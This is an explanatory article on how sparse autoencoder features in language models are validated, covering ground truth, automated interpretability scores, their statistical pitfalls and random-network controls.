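# Validating sparse autoencoder features against known ground truth

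## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what there is to validate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces, one list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by looking inside it.

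The parts may not actually stand for those things, and nobody has a verified account of a language model's internals to check them against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) call this lack of ground truth a critical challenge for the whole approach. Ground truth here means a fact about the data or the system that we can know without relying on the SAE or on a language model's description of it.

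### Why single neurons are hard to read

The neuron, a single number in a layer's output, is the natural thing to inspect first. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in large language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

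The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference, since one active feature will look like several others being slightly active. This interference does little harm when features are rarely active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

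Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. If two features each lie along one neuron's axis and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain perpendicular (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. Researchers have observed superposition in toy networks but assume it in large ones, and SAEs rely on that assumption.

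### How an SAE works

Call the activation vector x. The SAE has an encoder, which turns x into a longer list z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices that the SAE learns, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. The dictionary size is the number of latents, normally much larger than the number of dimensions in x. For example, Korznikov and colleagues use 73,728 latents for a layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every dimension.

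In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent activations, which penalises the SAE for every latent it uses, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. L0 and explained variance summarise the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

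For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features, "red", "triangle" and "dog", in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Shi and colleagues use the same geometry. An active feature has strength 2. One SAE has exactly these three directions in its encoder and decoder. It has no offsets, and its σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A second SAE adds a fourth latent with direction (0.5, 0.87), and its σ keeps only the largest entry.

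| Input | Activation x | Three-latent SAE: z | Its reconstruction | Four-latent SAE: z | Its reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | exact | (2, 0, 0, 0) | exact |
| triangle | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | exact | (0, 2, 0, 0) | exact |
| dog | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0, 2) | exact | (0, 0, 2, 0) | exact |
| red and triangle | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | exact |

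If the four inputs are equally common, the three-latent SAE has an L0 of 1.25 and an explained variance of 0.93, while the four-latent SAE has an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 1. The four-latent SAE scores better on both metrics but is a worse account of the data, because its "red triangle" latent matches none of the three features and its "red" latent does not activate on red triangles. Even a perfect encoder for the true features would need two active latents on a red triangle, so optimising for sparsity favours the four-latent SAE.

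*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this merging in trained SAEs, along with two related effects. In feature splitting, a general latent such as "punctuation mark" is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover. For example, a latent for female names stops responding to "Lily" once another latent has specialised in that name.

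The common designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on a sparsity penalty in the loss, which also makes the remaining activations too small. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the k largest values on each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps only the values above it, unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE instead changes the reconstruction task. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must each of a series of larger groups that include them, which encourages the early latents to stay general.

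Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which assumes that each latent represents a feature. Validation has to test that assumption. Here, "latent" means a unit of the SAE, and "feature" means what that unit is supposed to represent.

### Sparse probing and causal editing

Sparse probing, one of two common tests in this literature besides reconstruction, measures how well one or a few latents predict a concept that people have labelled. The version in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) takes texts with and without the concept, such as positive and negative product reviews, and averages each latent's activation over each text. It then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, high accuracy means that a single latent is enough to predict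 the label for most new texts.

In causal editing, an experimenter changes latents and observes the effect on the model's output. The standard test is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which measures whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the value of the supposed continent feature with its value on "Tokyo is a large city". The edit has worked if the model now outputs "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same edit on "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of intended changes that happen, the Isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two.

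To apply this to an SAE, Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and put it back into the model. They select the latents with a mask trained on 7,000 examples to do well on both scores. A good result therefore shows that training can find *some* set of latents that allows a clean edit, but not that any one latent in the set means "continent". Reconstruction error is also a concern, because the larger it is, the less the edited activation resembles anything the model itself would produce.

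### Three different claims about a latent

Someone who reports that an SAE "found a feature for X" may mean any of three things, and people often mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for the others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, but three distinctions matter most for a person checking a single latent.

The weakest claim is that the latent is active on a pattern in the input that someone can describe, such as legal citations, and inactive elsewhere. To support this claim, one needs to write a description from some texts and test it on others. The test has to include texts where the latent is inactive, because a description can fit the strongest examples and fail on everything else. Auto-interpretability scores provide this kind of evidence by having a language model write the description and then use it to predict where the latent is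 active. These scores only test the relation between the latent and the text, so a latent can score well even if the network never learned the pattern or doesn't use it.

A stronger claim is that the latent corresponds to a particular known concept. Testing this requires choosing the concept first, getting labels from a source other than the SAE, and counting both the times the latent is active without the concept and the times the concept appears without the latent being active. For example, a latent that is active only on female names, but never on "Lily", would look perfect to someone reading its top examples. Only a count of the missed cases would reveal the gap. When the true feature directions are known, as in artificial data, researchers can also compare them with the decoder directions, but that comparison does not show when the latent is active. Shi and colleagues report an experiment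 on artificial data by a researcher named Bal, in which 22 features had a closely matching decoder direction (a cosine similarity above 0.90). In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with as many as 17 in a deliberately degraded SAE.

A further claim is that the network computes with the feature. Prediction alone cannot establish this, because activations can contain information that later layers don't use. Even networks with random weights make many properties of their input easy to decode. Testing the claim requires changing the latent and checking that the output changes as the interpretation implies while unrelated outputs stay the same. The size of the effect also matters. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, single neurons detected French text in models of different sizes. Removing one such neuron raised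 the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A latent can also have the opposite problem of reliably changing the output when nobody can say what it represents.

### Where ground truth can come from

The cleanest source of ground truth is synthetic data. The researcher chooses a set of feature directions, decides how often each feature is active, adds the active ones together, and trains an SAE on the sums. Because every direction and activation is known, the researcher can measure feature recovery, meaning how closely the decoder directions match the true ones. However, the result is established only for data generated this way, and we don't know whether a language model's activations have a similar structure.

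A second source of ground truth is a system whose state follows from rules. A network trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games is given only lists of moves, but a short program can compute the position of every piece from those moves. Here the activations come from a trained network and the labels are exact, but the labels cover only the properties that the experimenter thought to compute.

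In domains without such rules, expert labels can serve as ground truth, for example when clinicians have marked medical recordings as normal or abnormal. But experts make mistakes and disagree, and they label what matters to their profession, which may not be what the network learned.

For language models themselves, the remaining ground truth is mostly facts about text, such as which letter a word starts with, what language a passage is in, or which country Paris belongs to. Researchers can check these facts in a dictionary or reference work and use them to test SAE features in the models they want to understand. But Karvonen and colleagues concede that concepts with reliable labels are a small subset of what a language model encodes, and that their label-based tests examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

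Collecting labels probably cannot produce a complete list of features, first because it is unclear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it was slightly circular. The number of latents does not show how many features there are, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues doubled that size, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. Some features may also not be single directions. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, although researchers dispute whether the circle is one feature or the result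 of several.

Because the list of labelled concepts is incomplete, a latent that matches nothing on it may still represent something real. When no latent matches a labelled concept, the SAE may have missed it or the network may never have represented it. The usual way to tell these apart is to train a linear probe, an ordinary classifier, on the full activations. If the probe succeeds where the latents fail, the SAE lost the information. If the probe also fails, the network may still represent the concept. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which two features share one dimension, and a linear readout explains at most half the variance of each, while a simple nonlinear one recovers both almost perfectly.

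All this matters most when SAEs are used to discover concepts that nobody specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is where SAEs are strongest, and that they do poorly compared with simpler methods when the concept is already known. Newly discovered concepts have no labels to test against, so confidence in them has to come indirectly, from how the same SAE performs on concepts that can be checked and from how high the scores are when the network or the SAE has learned nothing.

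## How automated interpretability scores work and what they can reward by mistake

An SAE can have tens of thousands or even millions of latents, too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models label them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source version for SAE latents with tests that need less compute, and the benchmark SAEBench adopted this approach.

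### From activations to a description

Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. The choice of text determines which latents researchers can describe. In one SAE with about 131,000 latents, 15% were never active on this text, compared with only 1% on the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAE's training data.

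A language model called the explainer then reads excerpts in which a latent was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Here it read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gave an example in a 2024 post. The marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good description would be "English idioms". Excerpts this short can't show a pattern that spans a long passage.

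A second language model, the scorer, receives the description and some new texts, and predicts where the latent is active. The score measures how good these predictions are. In the standard version, both models' information about the latent comes only from the text around its activations.

### Four ways to score a description

The common scores differ in what the scorer has to predict.

| Score | The scorer's task | The result | Expected from guessing |
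|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the latent is at each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activations | 0 |
| Detection | Say which texts activate the latent | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 with equal numbers of active and inactive texts |
| Fuzzing | Say in which texts the marked tokens are the right ones | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 with equal numbers of right and wrong markings |
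| Purity | Rate how clearly each text expresses the described concept | Average precision | The share of texts that express the concept |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half.

Simulation is the original score from Bills and colleagues. The scorer must make a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test only a few texts per latent. Detection needs only one yes-or-no answer per text, but it is also easier to pass. If the description is "the tight end position in American football", the scorer can pass by picking out the football texts, even if the latent is active on a different word in them.

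Fuzzing tests a description at the level of individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) uses purity, a metric from the FADE evaluation framework, alongside the other three. The scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept, and the evaluation drops the uncertain 1s. It then ranks the remaining texts from strongest to weakest activation of the latent. At each text that expresses the concept, it calculates the share of texts up to that point that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of five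 texts express the concept, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, so purity is 0.92. High purity means that the strongest activations occur on texts that express the concept, but the latent may still be inactive on other texts that express it.

### Why researchers use these scores

Cost is one reason to use automated interpretability. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each would cost about $590 with detection and $680 with fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. No other method produces a readable description of every latent in a large SAE at a similar price.

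The scores also correlate moderately with human judgments. In the same study, human raters judged 81 descriptions against 700 texts on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the description was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it correctly described the active tokens. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is high enough to separate mostly good descriptions from mostly bad ones, but too low for one latent's score to replace a person's judgment. The raters and the scorer were also judging much the same thing, whether a description fits a text, so their agreement is not evidence that the network uses the pattern.

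Papers from late 2026 still rely on the method. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small language model trained so that its neurons would be readable without an SAE. Its main quantitative evidence is an auto-interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model of similar performance. Korznikov was also first author on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that SAEs with parts held at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) criticises the usual tests, but its proposed replacement also has one language model write the descriptions and another judge them.

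### What a score of 0.90 means for a rare latent

Suppose that, given some description, the scorer answers "active" for 90% of the texts where the latent is active and for 10% of the texts where it isn't. On a test with equal numbers of both, 90% of the answers are right, so the score is 0.90. But most latents are active on very few texts. If this one is active on 1 text in 10,000, applying the same description to a million ordinary texts gives:

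| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Scorer answers "active" | 90 | 99,990 |

Only 90 of the 100,080 positive answers, or 0.09%, are right. Activating contexts are realistically rare in this example, since Paulo and colleagues put them at less than 0.01% of all contexts for a typical latent.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one inactive text in 11,000, for even half of the positive answers to be right. A test with ten inactive texts per latent gives almost no information about rates this low. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 90% of such tests would show no false alarms.

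Some of the false alarms may be the scorer's mistakes, so the 0.09% doesn't prove that the description is wrong. But a score of 0.90 isn't enough to show that the latent is active on the described pattern and hardly anywhere else. Anyone reporting such a score should give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so readers can calculate what they imply for a latent of any rarity.

Unbalanced tests can also reward a scorer that ignores the description. Karvonen and colleagues describe the SAEBench test set as 14 texts per latent: ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most strongly, and two more sampled in proportion to their activation. The score is accuracy. Since random texts almost never activate a given latent, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, for a score of 0.71. The current code may use different numbers, so anyone who uses it should check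 them and recompute this baseline.

Similar scores are not comparable when their tests have different floors, where the floor is the score from always answering "no". In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a mean of 0.839 for a widely used SAE with SAEBench's default settings. If the test set had the published composition, this score is 44% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. The sparse transformer's 0.866 comes from a test with ten active and ten inactive texts, where the floor is 0.50, so it is 73% of the way.

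EleutherAI's detection test is imbalanced in the other direction, with 50 active texts and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that always answers "yes" would be right 71% of the time. The group therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive texts, which gives any constant answer 0.50. Zhang and Wang point out that if the evaluation samples its test texts purely at random, a rare latent may be inactive on all of them, and a scorer that always answers "no" would then give every description a perfect score.

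### Wrong or trivial descriptions that still score well

EleutherAI discusses a latent that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but a detection test will rarely reveal this, because the scorer will correctly label all the active texts and few random inactive texts contain "stop". The test needs inactive texts that resemble the active ones, such as texts containing "the bus stop". EleutherAI tried to find such texts by taking ones that activate other latents with similar decoder directions.

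The description "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, but a test may not reveal this, depending on which active texts it includes. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations with descriptions written from a sample of all its activations. Those written from the strongest activations were more specific and better at ruling out inactive texts, but they failed more often on weaker activations. A test that uses only the strongest activations would miss these failures, so Paulo and colleagues tested ten texts from each tenth of the activation range, along with 100 inactive texts. Descriptions written from a sample of all activations, however, are sometimes too broad to be informative.

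A correct description can also reveal little about what the network has learned. Some latents activate on a single token wherever it appears. They are easy to describe and predict, but the token's identity is already in the model's input, so finding it in the activations is not evidence that the network has learned anything. These latents may be one reason SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks.

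EleutherAI devised a simple check for latents that respond to particular tokens largely regardless of context. It selects latents whose stronger activations involve at most 20 different tokens, inserts one of those tokens into a string of 19 random tokens, and records whether the latent is still active. A latent that nearly always stays active depends little on context. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the latents in early layers behaved this way. Reporting scores separately for these latents would show how much they affect an SAE's average score.

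The average score can mislead because it counts every latent equally, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang call a latent's average share of total activation its dominance. In the SAEs they studied, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of all activation. SAEBench scores a random sample of 1,000 latents. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, that sample would include on average only 0.15 of its ten most frequently active latents.

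To test whether dominant latents are harder to describe, Zhang and Wang show the scorer three texts on which a latent has low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them by activation. Guessing gives the right order 17% of the time. Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The difference is small, and for two of the seven SAE designs it was not statistically significant. It was larger for BatchTopK SAEs, where the scores were 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. An analysis that relies on the most active latents is therefore likely to use descriptions somewhat worse than the SAE's average.

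Ordering texts also catches an error that yes-or-no tests miss. A description might correctly say where a latent is active but swap the cases of strong and moderate activation. Yes-or-no tests such as detection and fuzzing check only where the latent is active, and the swapped description is as accurate about that as the correct one. In a trial with 80 artificial latents, the ordering test scored the correct description above the swapped one for all 80, while the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

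Low scores can also mislead, because some latents follow no simple pattern in the input but have a clear effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its detection score is only 0.6. To assess such a latent, a researcher has to change its activation and describe the resulting text.

### How much the scores depend on the procedure

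A description's score also depends on which texts, models and wording the researcher happened to use. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for SAEs on two models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one. They took roughly 250 latents for most experiments and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the body of text (the Pile, general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code)
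- the random draw of ten examples from each latent's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original or one of three paraphrases)

In a separate experiment, they compared three SAE designs while keeping everything else the same.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score from run to run, and about 0 if the differences between latents are no larger than the noise, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor and values above 0.75 good. In this table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

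| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on scores, except with fuzzing. Drawing new examples should have been equally harmless, but it left almost no stable differences between latents. Scores were also unstable when the body of text changed. This is easier to justify when the texts differ in kind, since a latent for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia, but it doesn't explain the instability between the Pile and another general collection of web text.

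The same latents did not stay at the top, either. With 250 latents, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 latents on average. Van der Ben and colleagues report that the overlap between top-ten lists for detection from different draws was 2.1 times chance on Pythia-160M and 1.0 times chance on Apertus-8B, so two lists shared less than one latent on average. Between paraphrases, the lists shared roughly nine latents out of ten. A researcher who picks the ten best-scoring latents from a single run for further study is therefore picking them almost at random.

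Similar descriptions can get different scores. For one latent in Pythia-160M, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. The variation in the simulation score must therefore have come mostly from the texts used to test the descriptions.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each choice. In their table, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation for simulation on Pythia-160M, the body of text for 38% and the SAE design for 2%, although the figure for the draw is 59% in their prose. For detection, the body of text accounts for 60%, the draw for 20% and the design for 1%. The largest share for SAE design in the table is 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B. The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so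 they evidently leave out the differences between individual latents.

These results make it unsafe to compare auto-interpretability scores from papers that used different procedures. SAE design may still affect the scores. When the procedure stayed the same, the largest difference between two designs on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, which is small to medium.

### Why the average can be stable when single scores are not

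Chanin's results seem to point the other way. He ran SAEBench's auto-interpretability test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculated that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be large enough to trust.

Both findings can be true, because Chanin measured the average over many latents, which can be precise to the second decimal place even when the score of any one latent is a rough estimate. If the errors of 1,000 latents are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average varies about 32 times less than a single score. A standard deviation of 0.004 in the average would then correspond to about 0.13 in a single score, or just under two answers on a test with 14 texts.

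The detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues report fit this explanation, but their simulation scores don't. These are the averages over all latents in each of the five draws:

| Score and model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
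| Simulation, Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Independent errors in 160 to 240 latents could not move the average from 0.52 to −0.12. The averages also rise and fall together in two unrelated models, as do the purity scores. This suggests that something in the sampling procedure shifted all the latents at once in each draw, for reasons that had little to do with the latents themselves.

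Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulation test as predicting activations token by token, but the prompt they print asks for one number per text. A correlation over whole texts has far fewer data points, so it is noisier. Their simulation results are therefore weak evidence about the original method of Bills and colleagues.

For detection, the low ICC has a simpler cause. Each latent's test had ten active and ten inactive texts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation between latents was also only about 0.05, so a single answer could change their order. More test texts per latent would help, and detection would need little extra compute to score them.

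Chanin derived his threshold of 0.016 from repeated tests of one fixed SAE, so it doesn't account for variation from retraining. In another experiment, he trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. The variants differed clearly on only 7 of 34 metrics, which did not include the auto-interpretability score. Showing that one SAE design produces more interpretable latents than another therefore requires training each design several times.

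### Checking and reporting a score

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for interpreting such scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one choice, by default the random draw of examples. Across these runs, the ICC should be at least 0.5, and the top lists should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

The second threshold is too low for most purposes. With 250 latents and lists of ten, twice the chance level is still less than one shared latent. Detection on Pythia-160M passes at 2.1 times chance, although its ICC of 0.18 fails. Reporting the number of shared latents is more informative. If the claim concerns only a few chosen latents, the best option is to score each one on several hundred new texts.

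Their reporting checklist covers the body of text, the number of activating examples and how the researcher selected them, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, which readers need to know because Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores. It also omits the number of active and inactive texts, which determines the score a constant answer would get, and a score for descriptions shuffled between latents, which shows how much the scorer achieves without relevant information.

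Van der Ben and colleagues stress that passing the check shows only that a score is repeatable, not that it measures the right thing. Chanin tested several other SAEBench metrics on artificial data with known features, but could not include the automated interpretability score because artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe in words. Researchers can still run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing and see what score it gets.

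## Control one: train the same SAE on a network with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text. If an SAE trained on it scores as well as an SAE trained on the real network, the score can't be evidence of anything the real network learned.

### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers first used this kind of control on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost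 the same even when all the weights were random. Such maps can't help anyone debug a network, because a broken network would produce nearly the same ones.

The saliency maps still looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, an image filter that involves no training, produces very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues showed that several saliency methods behave like edge detectors on a simple random network because of the way its architecture processes neighbouring pixels. A random network therefore passes on structure from its input, and an explanation method can pick up that structure.

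The outcome of the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. For these images, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both gave maps that clearly differed from a random network's, so both passed. A method may therefore fail a randomisation test because the task was too easy to reveal a difference between the trained and random networks.

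### How Heap and colleagues set up the comparison

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used five models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of research models. These are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The SAEs took their activations from this stream.

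The study compared the trained model with three random versions and a noise control:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | What remains of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Everything |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of each original matrix | The scale of the weights and the learned similarities between tokens |
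| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with matched mean and variance | Random, with matched mean and variance | The scale of the weights |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training | Nothing |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned | All the weights after the embeddings |

In all three random versions, each token still has one fixed vector, so the network starts from the same numbers whenever "papers" occurs. The noise control keeps the trained layers but removes the fixed link between token and vector. The activations then contain no information about which token was in the text, so descriptions should do no better than chance.

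Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per input and 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a collection of web text. They trained one SAE for every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents at random and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each latent and score it, mainly by fuzzing. They reported the scores as AUC.

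### Scores and reconstruction by layer and model size

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection results were similar. Scores declined in later layers of the three smaller models but not in the 1-billion-parameter one.

As models grew, scores rose in every version except the noise control, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed. Heap and colleagues say the random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, although in their captions for the same model they emphasize how similar the versions are. They suggest that scores rise with size because larger dictionaries have more specific latents. Their results give this little support, since the metrics stayed largely stable when they went from 16 to 128 latents per dimension on the 160-million-parameter model.

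Reconstruction didn't separate trained from random networks well either. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and random versions and often far lower for the noise control. The two re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, especially in the total activation of the latents. Heap and colleagues think this is because training changes the scale of the weights, and the re-randomised versions keep the trained scale.

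"Loss recovered", a common SAE metric, is meaningless for a random network. It measures how much of a model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and a random network predicts text very poorly with either.

For the two models tested with more training data (a billion tokens), the results were qualitatively similar. An SAE trained on only 1 million tokens scored much worse in later layers, so auto-interpretability scores do reflect some failures. But on the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time scored similarly to the standard one, even though it reconstructed the activations clearly worse.

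### Token entropy: what the scores leave out

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to yield simpler latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. They took the texts that activate the latent most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and divided by the total to get shares. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of token i. For example, with logarithms to base 2:

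| Latent | Shares of its activation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | "papers" 100% | 0 |
| B | "papers" 90%, "paper" 10% | 0.47 |
| C | Four surnames, 25% each | 2 |

Their published values run from 0 to 0.74 and evidently use a different scale, so they are only comparable with one another.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model. In the random versions it was lower and didn't rise, which means their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens throughout. The noise control had high entropy at every layer, as expected when no token has its own vector.

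The paper also prints the entropy and fuzzing score of 16 latents from each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. These are their averages, with the layers split into an earlier and a later half:

| Version | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
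| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

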